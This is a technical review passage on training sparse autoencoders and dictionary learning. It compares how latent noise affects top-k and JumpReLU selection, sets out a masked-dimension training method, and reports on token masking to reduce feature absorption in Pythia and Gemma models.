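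Baker and Li trained autoencoders on a one-layer language model, with about 256 of 2,048 latents active per token. Reconstruction became much worse when they turned the sampling on. To measure how stable the selection was, they ran each token through the encoder twice and calculated the overlap, which is the number of latents selected both times divided by the number selected at least once. For top-k, chance alone gives an overlap of 0.07.

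| Noise, σ | Top-k: explained variance | Top-k: overlap | JumpReLU: explained variance | JumpReLU: overlap | JumpReLU: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 270 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 270 |
| 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 268 |
| 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 331 |
| 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 122 |

The KL penalty was not the main cause. In a comparison at one noise level, removing it recovered only 3.9% of the lost reconstruction.

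Top-k fails under noise because it depends on tiny differences between pre-activations. In a trained autoencoder without noise, the median gap between the 256th and 257th largest pre-activations was 0.0001, and the weakest noise tested was about 500 times as large. At σ = 0.22, only 29% of the latents selected in one pass were among the 256 with the largest means, and 24% had a mean of zero and were selected only because of the noise.

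A more negative bias can protect a ReLU unit from noise, but this doesn't work for latents in a top-k layer, because lowering every bias by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged. JumpReLU has thresholds, and its selection was more stable, but strong noise moved its number of active latents far from the target of 256. At noise levels where that number stayed between 240 and 320, the overlap was nearly constant but the reconstruction still got worse as the noise increased, so unstable selection is not the only problem.

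Baker and Li conclude that the noise does not lead to more general features. They infer this from the selection and reconstruction results and did not measure how general each latent was. They also tested only one layer of one small model, with an eighth of the latents active, which is a large share for a sparse autoencoder. They suggest treating the choice of latents as a separate random decision, with a different path for their values, so that training can account for how noise affects the choice.

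### Hiding part of each example

Hiding data during training can help, whereas random noise on the latents does harm. Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding Data Helps*, studied dictionary learning when the data contain noise and the learned dictionary has more atoms than the true one. This is realistic because nobody knows the true number of atoms in advance.

The extra atoms let a dictionary get round the limit on active atoms. Suppose every input is a combination of k true atoms plus noise. If the learned dictionary also has atoms that each combine two true atoms, k coefficients can combine up to 2k true atoms. The signal needs only k of them, so the others can fit the noise. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary can have a lower error than the true one without containing its atoms. This holds even with unlimited data, a perfect search and an arbitrarily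 strong signal.

The theorem requires a very large dictionary. When the codes are bounded, it needs on the order of p²d atoms, where p is the number of true atoms and d is the dimension. For 200 true atoms in 100 dimensions, that is 4 million atoms, up to an unknown constant factor. The theorem doesn't establish that a dictionary two or five times too large will fail, so the experiments are more relevant to practice.

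The proposed remedy changes what the dictionary has to predict. For data with 100 dimensions, it works like this:

1. Pick 90 of the dimensions at random.
2. Use orthogonal matching pursuit to find a code from those 90 alone.
3. Use the code to predict the other 10, and measure the error on them.
4. Adjust the atoms to reduce that error, then pick a new set of dimensions.

The noise in each dimension is independent, so an atom that fits the signal helps predict the hidden dimensions, but one that fits noise in the visible dimensions does not. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, as the signal grows relative to the noise, the true dictionary's error on the hidden dimensions approaches the lowest possible value. The proof assumes that the true atoms overlap little in the visible dimensions and that k is known.

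In the experiments, each of 1,000 training examples combined five of 200 true atoms, with noise about as strong as the signal. Chidambaram and colleagues trained dictionaries of 200 to 1,000 atoms, starting each from separate examples. For every dictionary with more than 200 atoms, ordinary training made the atoms less accurate than they were at the start. Masked training improved them at every size except 1,000, where the dictionary had one atom for every training example. When the noise's standard deviation was a tenth as large, both methods recovered the true atoms almost perfectly.

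In a variational autoencoder, noise corrupts the code after the encoder has computed it, but the decoder still has to rebuild the same activations, so any wrongly selected latent adds error. Masking leaves the visible values intact and tests the code on values that weren't used to choose it. This works like a small cross-validation at every step, and penalises only patterns that don't carry over from one part of the input to another.

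For the same reason, hiding dimensions is unlikely to prevent absorption. In the earlier example, the atom that merges "lion" with "starts with L" predicts the hidden dimensions of "lion" just as well as the visible ones. The merged atom describes a real pattern in the data, although it obscures the general feature.

### Replacing tokens to reduce absorption

One way to try to reduce absorption is to change which features occur together. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." before running the language model, then trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the resulting activations. The masking changes only the training data, so the autoencoder still sees the whole vector it has to reconstruct.

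They used a hierarchical autoencoder with 4,096 latents, a design that already reduces absorption. In this table, a higher score means less absorption.

| Active latents | Pythia-160M, ordinary | Pythia-160M, masked | Gemma 2 2B, ordinary | Gemma 2 2B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

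The gains were largest for the sparsest codes, where absorption was worst. With 80 or 160 active latents, the method made absorption slightly worse on Gemma. These are single scores with no measure of spread across repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. On Pythia with 20 active latents, the share of variance explained fell from 72.2% to 71.3%. Replacing half of the tokens reduced absorption further but lowered that share to 69.5%.

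The latents also became somewhat more useful for classifying texts unlike the training data. At 20 active latents, the average score over eight such datasets rose by 1.5 points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma, although classifiers trained on the raw activations were still better. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report large gains in one measure of how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier. That result deserves less weight, because Baker and Li cite a 2026 audit in which a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders on the same measure.

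It isn't clear why the method works. Narayanaswamy and colleagues argue that replacing tokens changes the context of the remaining ones, and so breaks up features that usually occur together. This makes sense for features that depend on different tokens. If each of two tokens has a 70% chance of remaining, both remain only 49% of the time. But "lion" and "starts with L" are features of the same token, so replacing it removes both, and every remaining "lion" still starts with L.

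*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) suggests how replacement could help even then. It argues that latents mix features because the features often occur together, whether or not they are correlated. Replacing 30% of tokens makes "lion" and "starts with L" occur together 30% less often, although each also becomes rarer by the same amount. One could test this by replacing only the surrounding tokens and keeping the word itself. If absorption fell just as much, the change in context would be the more likely cause.
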